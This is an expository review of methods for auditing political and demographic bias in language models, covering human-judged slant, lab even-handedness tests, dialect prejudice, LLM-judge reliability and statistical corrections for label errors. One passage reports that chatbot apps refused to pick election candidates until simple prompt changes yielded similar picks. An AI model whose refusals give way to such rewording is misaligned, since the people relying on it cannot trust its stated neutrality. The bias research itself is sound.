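Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall used human judgments instead of a classifier. They showed people anonymous answers from different models to the same political question and asked about the answers' partisan slant, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). They collected 180,126 judgments from 10,007 Americans, about 18 per person, on 24 models and 30 topics.

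Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the answers as left-leaning, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. These judgments support Rozado's general conclusion more strongly than a second method using GPT-4o-mini, because that model's errors could not have affected them. They also concern answers about issues, so they don't depend on the records of particular politicians.

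The two studies disagree about individual companies. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's participants saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Rozado ranked the two Gemini models as the most biased of the 20. The studies used different questions and may have used different versions of Gemini. The direction of the lean looks fairly robust, unlike the order of the companies.

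Perceived slant measures how politically slanted an answer seems to American readers. It does not measure accuracy, since a correct answer can seem partisan to many people if one party disputes the facts. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall doubt that this explains their results, because their topics mostly concern values and members of both parties saw the slant. Perceived slant also does not measure how much an answer changes anyone's mind, or whether the model would lean the same way in another task. A short instruction to be neutral noticeably reduced perceived slant, especially among Republicans, so the slant depends partly on the prompt.

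Their study also found that language models are poor at predicting whether people will see another model's answer as biased, so an LLM judge is not a good substitute for the 10,007 people.

### What a neutral score means when models avoid the question

An audit can report a neutral average because the models write balanced answers or because they decline to give an opinion. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, tried to measure avoidance separately. They asked models how much they agreed with 105 political statements and let them answer freely. Another language model sorted the answers into four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer".

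ChatGPT 3.5 avoided taking a position 92.55% of the time, and the small model Llama 3.2-1B did so 55.02% of the time. Versions trained to be liberal or conservative did so only 0.42% to 12.56% of the time. Wachter and colleagues conclude that ready-made models are much less ideological than earlier studies claimed.

How often a model avoids taking a position is separate from which way it leans when it takes one. Suppose a model avoids 92.55% of statements, and 80% of its remaining answers lean left while 20% lean right. If a researcher scores avoidance as 0, left as -1 and right as +1, the average is about -0.04, which suggests that users seldom meet a partisan answer. If the researcher excludes the avoided statements, the average is -0.60, which suggests that the partisan answers users do meet usually lean left.

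The result also comes from a pilot study of two old models. The study's only label for a balanced answer was "prefer not to answer", so some of the avoidance may have been thoughtful discussion. The result provides little evidence about Rozado's texts, because a model that won't give a position on gun control will still describe a senator.

A chatbot can refuse to choose a candidate even when its underlying model has a strong preference. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) describes a test in which the design studio Convovo used the companies' developer interfaces and told the models to name one candidate in nearly 500 US midterm races. Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97%. According to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, the consumer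 apps refused the same request, but simple changes to the prompt produced largely similar recommendations.

OpenAI says the test doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT, which is a fair objection to using the 97% to describe ordinary answers. A forced choice also turns even the slightest preference into a definite answer, so a figure near 100% shows that the preference is consistent but not that it is strong. Still, a sentiment tool that scored the apps' polite refusals would have found no difference between the two companies.

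Opposite opinions can also produce a neutral average. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive*, compared 31 models with American voters, legislators and judges. Mistral Nemo took strongly liberal positions on healthcare, immigration and abortion and strongly conservative ones on gun control and policing. Most models looked moderate compared with Supreme Court justices but distinctly liberal compared with voters. Aldahoul and colleagues avoid the term "political bias" because it implies a departure from neutrality, and nobody has defined neutrality well.

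Slant can occur without any change of tone. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), an audit by the Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton University, had 160 Americans put the same questions to their own ChatGPT accounts with the memory feature on and off, shortly before the 2026 midterms. Two LLM judges from different companies rated each answer from -3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans). With memory on, answers moved towards the user's side by 0.10 standard deviations. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

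These preliminary results show a very small shift, but the researchers found no substantial difference in tone or sources. The slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasized, which a sentiment tool would probably miss.

### What the laboratories measure instead

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in late 2025, and neither test measures sentiment polarity. Both companies published under political pressure and had an interest in good results. Fortune (2025) connects Anthropic's announcement with the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI".

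OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from an emotionally charged liberal question to an emotionally charged conservative one. A grader, GPT-5 thinking, looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than another without being asked to
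- refusing a political question without good reason

The grader gives each answer a score from 0 (no bias) to 1. OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3, and says the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than its earlier models. The models showed more bias on charged liberal questions than on charged conservative ones. Even OpenAI's own reference answers didn't score zero, so a small score is hard to interpret on its own. The grader was also one of the models being tested.

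OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use show signs of political bias. This figure depends heavily on how often people discuss politics. If one response in 1,000 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of the political ones.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests that ask for the same kind of help for opposing sides of an issue, such as persuasive essays for and against a policy. The main measure is even-handedness, or whether both answers are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. Two other measures record whether an answer acknowledges opposing views and whether the model refuses. A sentiment tool would be of little use for this, because two equally good essays can differ greatly in tone.

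Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. For even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Sonnet 4.5 itself 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Llama 4 acknowledged opposing views in 31% of its answers, nearly as often as Sonnet 4.5 (35%), but scored far lower for even-handedness, so the measures can diverge.

Anthropic checked the grader against GPT-5, which agreed with it on 92% of pairs. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, because most pairs pass. The six scores average about 90%, and two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82%, which puts kappa at roughly 0.56. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed with one another on only 85% of pairs. Anthropic concludes that models grade more consistently than people, but consistency is evidence of reliability, not validity.

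The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* attributes this to GPT-5 sometimes passing pairs in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Measuring even-handedness instead of polarity therefore still requires defining the property and checking the labels.

Anthropic has since repeated the evaluation on newer models, reporting 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6 in April 2026. In October it reported 99% for its three Claude 5.5 models, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on a machine-run news site. The site ran its own small test with a judge from another company, and two of those models passed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. A score of 34 is compatible with a true rate from about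 82% to 98%, so the test can't confirm a figure as precise as 99%. Nearly every pair now passes Anthropic's evaluation, so it can no longer distinguish much between the company's best models.

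## Can the tone of a text reveal an attitude of the model that wrote it?

Political audits describe what models wrote in answer to particular requests. A council choosing a chatbot for its website wants to know how it will answer requests nobody has tried yet. Researchers often extrapolate from tested requests to untested ones by attributing an attitude to the model.

### What would count as an attitude

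The gap of 0.31 between miners and teachers in the invented study is not enough to attribute an attitude to the model. The gap also has to stay in the same direction across rewordings, tasks and roles, such as when the model writes as a local journalist instead of an assistant. It should also match behaviour other than tone, such as how the model ranks applicants for a flat.

Consistency is a matter of degree. Suppose she measures the gap in many different tasks and finds an average of g and a standard deviation of s. If the gaps roughly follow a normal distribution, the chance that the next task reverses the direction is

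Φ(−g / s)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. With an average gap of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the chance of a reversal is about 2%. With the same average and a standard deviation of 0.20, it is 31%, and she can't tell a housing office much about what to expect.

The best argument for attributing attitudes to models is that it helps people predict what the models will write. A pattern that holds across many kinds of request helps users anticipate the next answer, even if they have no theory of what happens inside the model.

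The argument against inferring an attitude from tone is that the prompt, an assigned persona or a trained style can produce the same tone. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example from the social network X, which has a feature that lets the chatbot Grok explain a user's post. The researchers followed the feature's published instructions and found that Grok's explanations agreed with pro-life posts about abortion more often than with pro-choice ones. They traced the difference to one guideline that X had given the model. Someone who saw only the explanations could easily have attributed the slant to Grok itself. Users see the slant whatever its cause, but the cause matters to anyone who wants to remove the slant or use the same model elsewhere.

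### Stated opinions and edited posts

In their main experiment, Tsirtsis and colleagues tested whether the opinion a model states in one task carries over to another. They asked nine models to improve social media posts while preserving the original voice and meaning. The posts included stance-labelled tweets from the collection that Mohammad and colleagues used.

For each topic, five classifiers compared a text with human texts for and against the target. Their combined score ran from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The slant of an edit is its score minus the original's score, so an edit that moves a post on feminism from 0.60 to 0.70 has a slant of +0.10. The researchers included only edits that stayed on the same side of the argument as the original, because users would be unlikely to publish an edit that contradicted them.

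When Google's Gemma 3 12B edited posts, it moved them towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, and the other models behaved much the same. The researchers also asked the models for statements of their own and scored these in the same way. Across model-topic pairs, stated opinion correlated with editing slant at 0.41, so it accounted for only about 17% of the variation in slant. On atheism, the models' statements were favourable but their edits tended to push posts against it.

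The correlation of 0.41 is imprecise because it is based on only 30 pairs, from five models and six topics. Even if the pairs were independent, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.67. The real uncertainty is larger because the models resemble one another.

Polishing could also raise a score for reasons unrelated to opinion, for instance if tidy prose looks more like the human texts that argue in favour. The researchers checked their method by adding ideological viewpoints to the instructions. The slants moved as expected, and the slant in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed as the viewpoints became more conservative. The scores therefore respond to opinion, although polishing could still add a constant error. The check also weakens the case that the model has a fixed attitude, since a few words of instruction could reverse the slant.

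The two tasks give inconsistent results for atheism, but on many other topics their results at least agree in direction. A researcher may therefore have to establish a model's attitudes one topic at a time.

### Can a model describe its own tendencies?

Asking a model about itself would take much less work than observing it in many tasks. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested whether such answers predict a model's behaviour. Earlier studies had mostly used human personality questionnaires, which may cover the wrong things. Contreras wrote 300 items about habits specific to chatbots, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and had each model answer every item 30 times.

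The answers were very stable and formed five traits. Contreras then collected 2,500 answers to ordinary requests from the same models. Three LLM judges rated all 2,500 answers for the five traits, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table shows how well the measures agreed on which models had more of each trait.

| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and LLM judges | People and LLM judges |
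|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | -0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | -0.14 | -0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | -0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and LLM judges agreed moderately well about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves had almost no correlation, on average, with people's ratings. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it nearly two standard deviations more guarded. Noise in the human ratings can't explain the low average correlation, because those ratings were consistent enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. Verbosity was a partial exception, but its uncertainty interval included zero.

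The questionnaire's results also depended on how the items were worded. Contreras wrote some items as direct statements and others as short scenarios about the same habits. The models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of -0.07. A model can therefore give the same answer 30 times without showing the same tendency when the format changes.

The first row of the table shows that self-reports of responsiveness, which is roughly how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, agreed much better with LLM judges than with people. A researcher who checked the questionnaire only against LLM judges would have thought it worked. Differences in length, formatting and exclamation marks did not explain the agreement. Models may have learned a similar picture of a good assistant, which affects both how they describe themselves and how they rate others.

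The evidence for this is thin. The difference was significant for only one trait out of five (p = 0.04), without a correction for multiple tests. Five independent tests would produce at least one result that strong by chance about 19% of the time. Contreras calls the pattern suggestive. Correcting for noise raises the correlation with people from 0.18 to 0.26, which narrows the gap a little. The traits are habits of style, not opinions about a target, so the study is only indirect evidence about attitudes. Still, the study is a good reason not to treat a model's description of itself as evidence of how it behaves.

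### Praise for a group and prejudice against its dialect

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) reports a more serious split between what models write about African Americans and how they judge people who write in African American English. The researchers adapted the matched guise, a sociolinguistic method in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in different dialects.

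They gave language models a tweet in African American English or Standardized American English, in a prompt such as "a person who says ... tends to be". One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up", and its standard version began "I am so happy when I wake up". The prompts never mentioned race. The researchers then measured the probability that the model gave to various adjectives as the next word. For a matched pair of texts, the association between an adjective and the dialect is

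log [P(adjective | dialect text) / P(adjective | standard text)]

If the probability of "lazy" is 0.0022 after the dialect text and 0.0020 after the standard one, the ratio is 1.1 and the score is about 0.095. One pair proves little, but the researchers had 2,019 matched pairs. They also compared 2,000 tweets in each dialect that were not matched in meaning.

"AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect" tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were asked directly about African Americans, the adjectives they associated most strongly with the group were all positive, such as "brilliant". When only the use of African American English indicated a speaker's race, the strongest associations were all negative, such as "lazy". Running a sentiment tool on the direct descriptions would not have revealed this prejudice.

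Training seems to have widened the split. The researchers compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, its successor trained with human feedback, on a favourability scale from -2 to 2. The adjectives for African Americans improved from 0.22 to 1.05, while those for speakers of the dialect went from -1.15 to -1.03, a change that could be due to chance. In the other models, larger versions showed less prejudice when the prompt named the group but more when it used the dialect.

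The associations also extended to decisions. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs than speakers of the standard dialect. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they chose conviction in 68.7% of cases for African American English and 62.1% for the standard dialect. When the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for the standard dialect.

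This is much stronger evidence of an attitude than a sentiment score, because the direction of the effect was the same across differently worded prompts and across adjectives, jobs and verdicts. Hofmann and colleagues also tested texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors, and concluded that a general dislike of dialects or mistakes could not adequately explain the results. The size of the effect in practice is less certain, because a real employer's software would process a CV and not just a tweet, and a court would consider more than one sentence.

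"Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality" describes the prejudice as something language models maintain "on a deeper level" beneath a polite surface. The results don't require that interpretation, because the name "African Americans" and text written in African American English are different inputs, and each produces a repeatable response. The evidence supports an unfavourable attitude to speakers of the dialect, but not a single attitude, good or bad, to African Americans in general.

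### Do newer models show the same split?

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3 rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits. The models still rated the African American English versions worse on traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gap grew when the models saw both versions together, which is closer to how an employer might use a model to rank applicants.

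Naming the dialect widened the gap further, which Kondapally and colleagues present as contrary to the earlier findings. The two results may be compatible, because Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans without giving the model a tweet to judge, while Kondapally and colleagues added a dialect label to a tweet the model was already judging. They also asked the model to rate the tweet's content, not its author, so a low score for sophistication could partly reflect informal wording.

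*Aligning to What?* (2025) provides more direct evidence against this. It used the same kind of test and found that every model it studied was unfavourable to African Americans even when the prompt named the group, so models are not always outwardly polite in such cases.

Abdullah and Orji (2026) ran the widest replication, in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*. They gave ten open-weight models 260 sentences in four varieties of English and measured the probability of adjectives describing the writer as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. All ten models associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than Standard American English. Nigerian Standard English, the formal variety used by educated speakers, did better than Standard American English for tenants but worse as the relationship became more personal.

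If consistency across roles is the test, these models have an unfavourable attitude to speakers of Nigerian Pidgin but no steady attitude to speakers of Nigerian Standard English. However, a language model wrote the Nigerian versions, and although two native speakers checked them, the sentences may still differ from how Nigerians write.

Haq and Saldías point to a possible cause, citing research in which reward models, which score candidate answers during training, often gave lower scores to texts in African American English. Training with such scores could preserve the prejudice even while it makes direct statements about race more polite. The study by Kondapally and colleagues tested three models from 2024, so it doesn't show how large the gap is in the leading chatbots of late 2026.

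### Are the agents on Moltbook constructive?

Studies of Moltbook often infer the character of AI agents from tone without comparable tests. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* inferred that the community was "highly constructive" because few labels were negative, but it names no sentiment tool and describes no check against human labels. An AI agent helped carry out the paper's sentiment analysis.

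A low share of negative posts can have different causes. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected over a million Moltbook posts and found that 57% were machine-readable commands for minting or trading a digital token. On one day in February, the commands made up 96% of all posts. These commands express no goodwill, but they lower the share of negative posts by adding to the total. If 8% of all posts in such a collection were negative and none of the commands were, 19% of the other posts would be negative. Agents also complained about the commands in 305 of the 886 posts that discussed them.

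Feng and colleagues also infer a character trait, a preference for handling conflict neutrally or coldly, from the finding that hostile comments seldom drew replies. But almost two thirds of all posts received no comments, and replies to comments were rare throughout the network. The lack of replies to hostile comments is evidence of avoidance only if friendly comments got more.

The same problem affects the claim by Ben chaabane and colleagues that replies neutralise negative content. About 53% of replies to negative texts were neutral, but that was normal for the site, where 54% of all comments were neutral. Replies to negative texts were also more likely to be negative than comments overall (30% compared with 20%).

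Studies that measure specific emotions differ on which is most common after neutral. Li and colleagues found happiness in 16% of posts and fear in only 2%. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) found that curiosity was the most common. But *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that fear made up 43% of the non-neutral labels. Li and colleagues and Dube and colleagues seem to have used the same kind of emotion classifier, but Dube and colleagues covered a longer period and included 2.8 million comments. Agents can therefore look happy or fearful depending on which texts a researcher includes.

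Dube and colleagues also inspected the software that runs most of the agents. They concluded that an agent's identity file, its instructions and the text it has just received largely determine what it writes. The top 1% of agents produced 76% of all posts and comments, so an average over the network mostly reflects a few busy accounts.

Public profiles are also a poor guide. Feng and colleagues compared agents' posts with their own profiles and with randomly chosen ones. Only 5.8% of posts matched the agent's own profile closely enough to meet a threshold set so that 5% of random pairings would pass. This need not contradict Dube and colleagues, because a short public profile may omit much of the identity file.

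Some of the calm in Moltbook posts could still come from a real tendency of the underlying models. *The Moltbook Files* reports anger as the main emotion in only 63 of about 229,000 posts and suggests that training against hostile language may be responsible. To test this, researchers would need to run the same models with other personas and outside Moltbook.

Other researchers make weaker claims about their sentiment labels. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) averages VADER and TextBlob scores, but describes the result as an approximate computed column, not a validated measurement. It notes that nobody has independently tested the two tools on agents' writing and that cryptocurrency slang such as "moon" and "pump" may distort the scores. Ben chaabane and colleagues claim only to describe the text. Li and colleagues found that 56% of posts about greetings and community rituals were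 positive, compared with 12% of posts about security. They interpret the friendly tone as a signal of participation, not as evidence of bonding.

### Assumptions about the world in a VADER score

*Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* describes a simulation in which agents representing 77 communities in Chicago chose among 27 combinations of bus fares, sales taxes and driver fees. GPT-4o's explanations were all positive in tone, while nearly a third of Claude 3.5's were neutral or negative. The study suggests that such tone may encode "deeper assumptions about the world" and later describes the difference as one of "model-level attitudes".

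This claim depends on a link between tone and other behaviour, and the votes give little evidence of one. The table shows the average policy that each model's agents ranked first when they had no extra local data.

| Policy | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales tax | 0.98% | 0.80% |
| Bus fare | $0.78 | $0.95 |
| Driver fee per trip | $0.51 | $0.55 |

The two models' average preferences were broadly similar, according to the study, despite the striking difference in tone. Claude's votes and sentiment scores both varied more than the other model's, but a comparison of two models can't show that the two kinds of variation are connected.

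The tone also changed with the prompt. When the researchers added local statistics to it, some of Claude's average scores moved by more than 1.0, half of VADER's scale. The researchers instructed every agent to consider income, spending and access to daily destinations, so an explanation for a poor community may mention hardship even if the model has no gloomy view of the world.

A habitual writing style is a simpler explanation for GPT-4o's positive scores. Researchers could test it by asking both models to explain the same vote for the same community, then comparing the scores with each model's usual tone on uncontroversial subjects. If the models differ mainly when they write about poor communities, the study's suggestion that GPT-4o underestimates hardship would be more plausible.

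## How can the errors be reduced or corrected?

Researchers can avoid many errors by choosing a tool that measures the opinion they care about instead of general tone. They can then use a sample of human labels to measure the remaining errors and correct the results.

### Tuning a classifier to one target

In *Stay Tuned*, Griswold, Robbins and Pollard (2025) compared ready-made tools with models tuned to judge stance towards Joe Biden or Donald Trump. Two people scored tweets from ordinary users on a scale from -1 (against the candidate) to +1 (in favour), and their scores agreed closely.

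Before any tuning, GPT-4o's stance scores correlated with the human scores at 0.78. SiEBERT, a ready-made sentiment classifier, reached 0.54 on tweets that named only Biden. VADER did worst on stance towards Biden in tweets that named both men, with a correlation of -0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The researchers then tuned a separate version of each model for each candidate, using 250 hand-scored tweets. The tuned GPT-4o gave the best results overall, and tuning helped most when a tweet named both candidates. But the gain was often small. GPT-4o did nearly as well untuned when the prompt contained four scored examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning. This tuning did not significantly improve SiEBERT or the other small classifier. A good prompt may therefore be enough for a capable model.

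Tuning requires a lot of hand scoring if a study has many targets. At 250 texts per target, an audit of 290 public figures, like Rozado's, would need 72,500 hand-scored texts for tuning alone. Griswold and colleagues also tried a substitute for hand scoring. They assumed that members of Congress favour their own party's candidate and oppose the other one, and this assumption correlated well with human stance scores (0.87). Models tuned on it usually beat untuned ones on ordinary users' tweets too. For chatbot prose, a researcher could ask a model to write texts for and against a target and use the assigned side as the label, but such texts would probably be blunter than the balanced answers she wants to score.

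The study has weaknesses as a guide to chatbot prose. Its texts had at most 280 characters, and computing costs limited the researchers to a single split between tuning and test data. Accuracy also differed between targets, which can distort comparisons between them. On tweets from Congress, GPT-4o's step-by-step scores correlated with party affiliation at 0.88 for Trump but 0.80 for Biden.

### Giving an LLM judge a definition

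An LLM judge needs no tuning data, but its instructions must define what it should look for. Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) wrote an unusually careful definition of bias in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*. They asked chatbots realistic questions in versions that differed only in the user's sex, race or religion. In one question, a company founder wanted an email proposing how to split the shares among three founders. Grok 4 proposed a 40% share for a male user but an equal three-way split, 33% each, for a female user. The two emails could be equally polite, so a sentiment tool would probably miss the difference.

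The judge, GPT-5 mini, saw three answers to each version together. It scored how strong the bias was, whether the difference was relevant to the question, whether the answers acknowledged the bias openly, and whether the difference came from a refusal. Leaving refusals aside, the combined score was

bias × (1 − relevance / 5) × (1 − acknowledgment / 5)

where each part ran from 1 to 5. With a bias of 4 and a relevance of 1, the score is 2.56 if the answers don't acknowledge the bias and 0 if they acknowledge it fully. This keeps a chatbot that discusses a stereotype from looking as biased as one that applies it. It also gives a zero to a chatbot that acknowledges a stereotype and then applies it anyway.

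Judging is cheap. It cost about $0.30 for some 1,600 answers to the questions about religion, while generating the answers with Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about $8. Staab and colleagues report that the judge's scores correlated well with those of 47 people. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers about sex again, the differences were small and went in both directions.

Two judges don't always agree. In *From Individuals to Interactions* (Xu and Wang, 2025), models wrote stories about a man and a woman, and LLM judges picked the character with the higher status. Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, picked the woman more often in stories by all six models, but a smaller judge picked the man slightly more often in stories by two of them. For GPT-4o's stories, both judges picked the woman more often, by 13 percentage points with one judge and 25 with the other. A study that used only one judge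 could have got the size of the gap badly wrong, and for two models its direction too.

Human raters can show where a language model used as a judge goes wrong. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026), five models wrote one-sentence explanations of what speakers meant in interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged all the explanations, and trained people rated 60 of them. The judge's ranking of the five models correlated with the human ranking at 0.60, which could easily be chance with so few models, but both agreed on which two were worst. Han and colleagues therefore recommend using a judge to eliminate weak models, not to choose the best one.

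The judge tended to reward literal wording and penalize reasonable inferences. When an interviewer said, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", a model explained that the speaker was astonished. People rated this explanation 4.89 out of 5 for overall quality, but the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because it included information the speaker had not stated. Such a judge might label a text neutral whenever its author implies an opinion without stating it. Newer judges may do better, but researchers can only find out by comparing the judges' labels with people's.

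People can also compare texts directly. In the study of miners and teachers, a reader could see one paragraph about each group, with the names masked, and choose the one that gives a better impression of its subject. The reader then doesn't have to decide where "neutral" begins. With 400 choices, the share favouring teachers would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. The result would be relative, though, so it wouldn't show whether either group was described favourably.

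### Correcting a share of labels

Every tool makes some mistakes, but a researcher who knows how often it makes them can correct the totals. Let p be the true share of negative texts. The tool's sensitivity, s, is the share of truly negative texts that it labels negative. Its false positive rate, f, is the share of other texts that it wrongly labels negative. The observed share of negative labels combines the texts it catches with those it labels wrongly:

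observed share = s × p + f × (1 − p) = f + (s − f) × p

Solving for p gives

true share = (observed share − f) / (s − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to LLM judges. The formula dates from 1978, and researchers also use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It requires s to be larger than f, since otherwise a negative label is no evidence that a text is negative.

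The BOLD results of Dhamala and colleagues show how much the correction can matter. VADER's negative shares were 6.9% for actors and 4.7% for actresses, its sensitivity was 0.531 and its false positive rate was about 0.033. If these rates apply to both sexes, the true shares are

men: (0.069 − 0.033) / (0.531 − 0.033) = 0.072

women: (0.047 − 0.033) / (0.531 − 0.033) = 0.028

Correcting for these errors doubles the gap between men and women from 2.2 to 4.4 percentage points. The men's share of negative texts rises because VADER misses more negative texts than it wrongly flags, while the women's share falls because it wrongly flags more than it misses. With these error rates, VADER overstates any true share below about 6.6% and understates any share above it.

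But nobody has published the error rates for each sex. The next table keeps the sensitivity at 0.531 and varies the false positive rate.

| False positive rate, men | False positive rate, women | Corrected share, men | Corrected share, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | 3.3% | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| 5.5% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| 4.4% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 4.9% |
| 5.5% | 1.1% | 2.9% | 6.9% |

Raising only the men's rate to 5.5% almost eliminates the gap. But the known 3.3% rate is an average over both sexes, so a higher rate for men implies a lower one for women. The last two rows keep that average, assuming equal numbers of texts about each sex. The gap nearly disappears in the third row and reverses in the fourth. The same published labels are therefore compatible with a bias against men, no bias or a bias against women.

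A researcher comparing groups has to estimate the error rates for each group separately. The 1,960 labelled BOLD texts would have been just about enough for the false positive rate. With equal numbers of men and women, the margin of error for the difference between their rates would be about 1.6 percentage points, so the researcher could probably detect a difference of 2.2 points. Sensitivity is harder to estimate because only about 100 of the texts were truly negative. With 50 of these for each sex, the margin of error for the difference in sensitivity is about 20 points.

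The formula can also reveal a bad estimate. If a tool labels 8% of texts negative and its estimated false positive rate is 10%, the corrected share is below zero, so at least one of the figures must be inaccurate.

### When people alone do better

The correction magnifies uncertainty because it divides by s − f, the tool's sensitivity minus its false positive rate. If these rates are 0.95 and 0.05, an error of one percentage point in the observed share becomes 1.1 points. With VADER's rates on BOLD, it becomes two points.

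The formula has the same structure as the earlier one linking positive tone to stance, so in principle it could also turn tone scores into estimates of stance. But in the Kavanaugh tweets, the tone scores contained too little information about stance for a correction to work well. The positive shares for supporters and opponents differed by only 0.03, and dividing by that would turn an error of one percentage point into an error of 33 percentage points.

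Anyone with enough human labels to correct a tool could also ignore the tool and report the human labels directly. Lee and colleagues worked out when the tool is still worth using. Suppose it labels a share q of the negative texts correctly and the same share of the others, and that it can score an unlimited number of texts. The corrected estimate is then more precise than the human labels alone only if the true share lies between

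1/2 − √(1/2 − 1 / (4(2q − 1)²)) and 1/2 + √(1/2 − 1 / (4(2q − 1)²))

If q is below about 0.85, no share satisfies this condition. At 0.90, shares from 17% to 83% satisfy it, and at 0.95, shares from 6% to 94% do. For a rare property, such as negative tone in mostly neutral text, even a very accurate tool may add nothing to this kind of estimate.

On BOLD, using human labels alone gives a more precise estimate of the overall share of negative texts than using them to correct VADER. The 1,960 labels alone give an estimate of about 5.1%, with a margin of error of one percentage point. Using the same labels only to correct VADER would give a margin of about 1.8 points, no matter how many more texts VADER scored.

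Lee and colleagues also tested seven LLM judges on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbot answers. None was accurate enough to improve on the human votes alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons, even the small GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough. On Chatbot Arena, the correction still reduced the bias in the raw results for all six chatbots they evaluated, but the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

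### Combining a few human labels with many scores

Prediction-powered inference uses the same ingredients differently. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to get valid intervals for averages and regression results without assuming anything about the model that supplies the scores. The basic estimate of an average is

tool's average on the unlabelled texts + average of (human score − tool score) on the labelled texts

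Suppose the tool gives an average score of 0.31 to the researcher's 2,000 unlabelled paragraphs about miners. People read another 100, chosen at random, and rate their stance towards the miners from -1 to +1. The human ratings average 0.60 and the tool's scores for the same 100 average 0.33, so she adds the difference, 0.27, to 0.31 and gets a corrected average of 0.58. For teachers, the tool's scores average 0.62 on the unlabelled paragraphs. On the labelled ones, the human ratings average 0.61 and the tool's scores average 0.63, so the corrected average is 0.60.

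The correction reduces the gap from 0.31 to 0.02. The tool had scored the miners' paragraphs lower because they mentioned damaged lungs and closed pits, and the human ratings corrected for this. The corrected numbers measure stance even though the tool measures tone, because the people rated stance. The corrected gap is not very precise, though. If the difference between human and tool scores has a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group, the margin of error is about 0.14.

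A poor tool can add more noise than information. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version of the estimate that multiplies every tool score by a number λ. If λ is 0, the estimate uses only the human scores, and if λ is 1, it is the basic estimate above. *PPI++* (2023) chooses λ from the data, and its results suggest that the tuned estimate is essentially never worse than the human scores alone.

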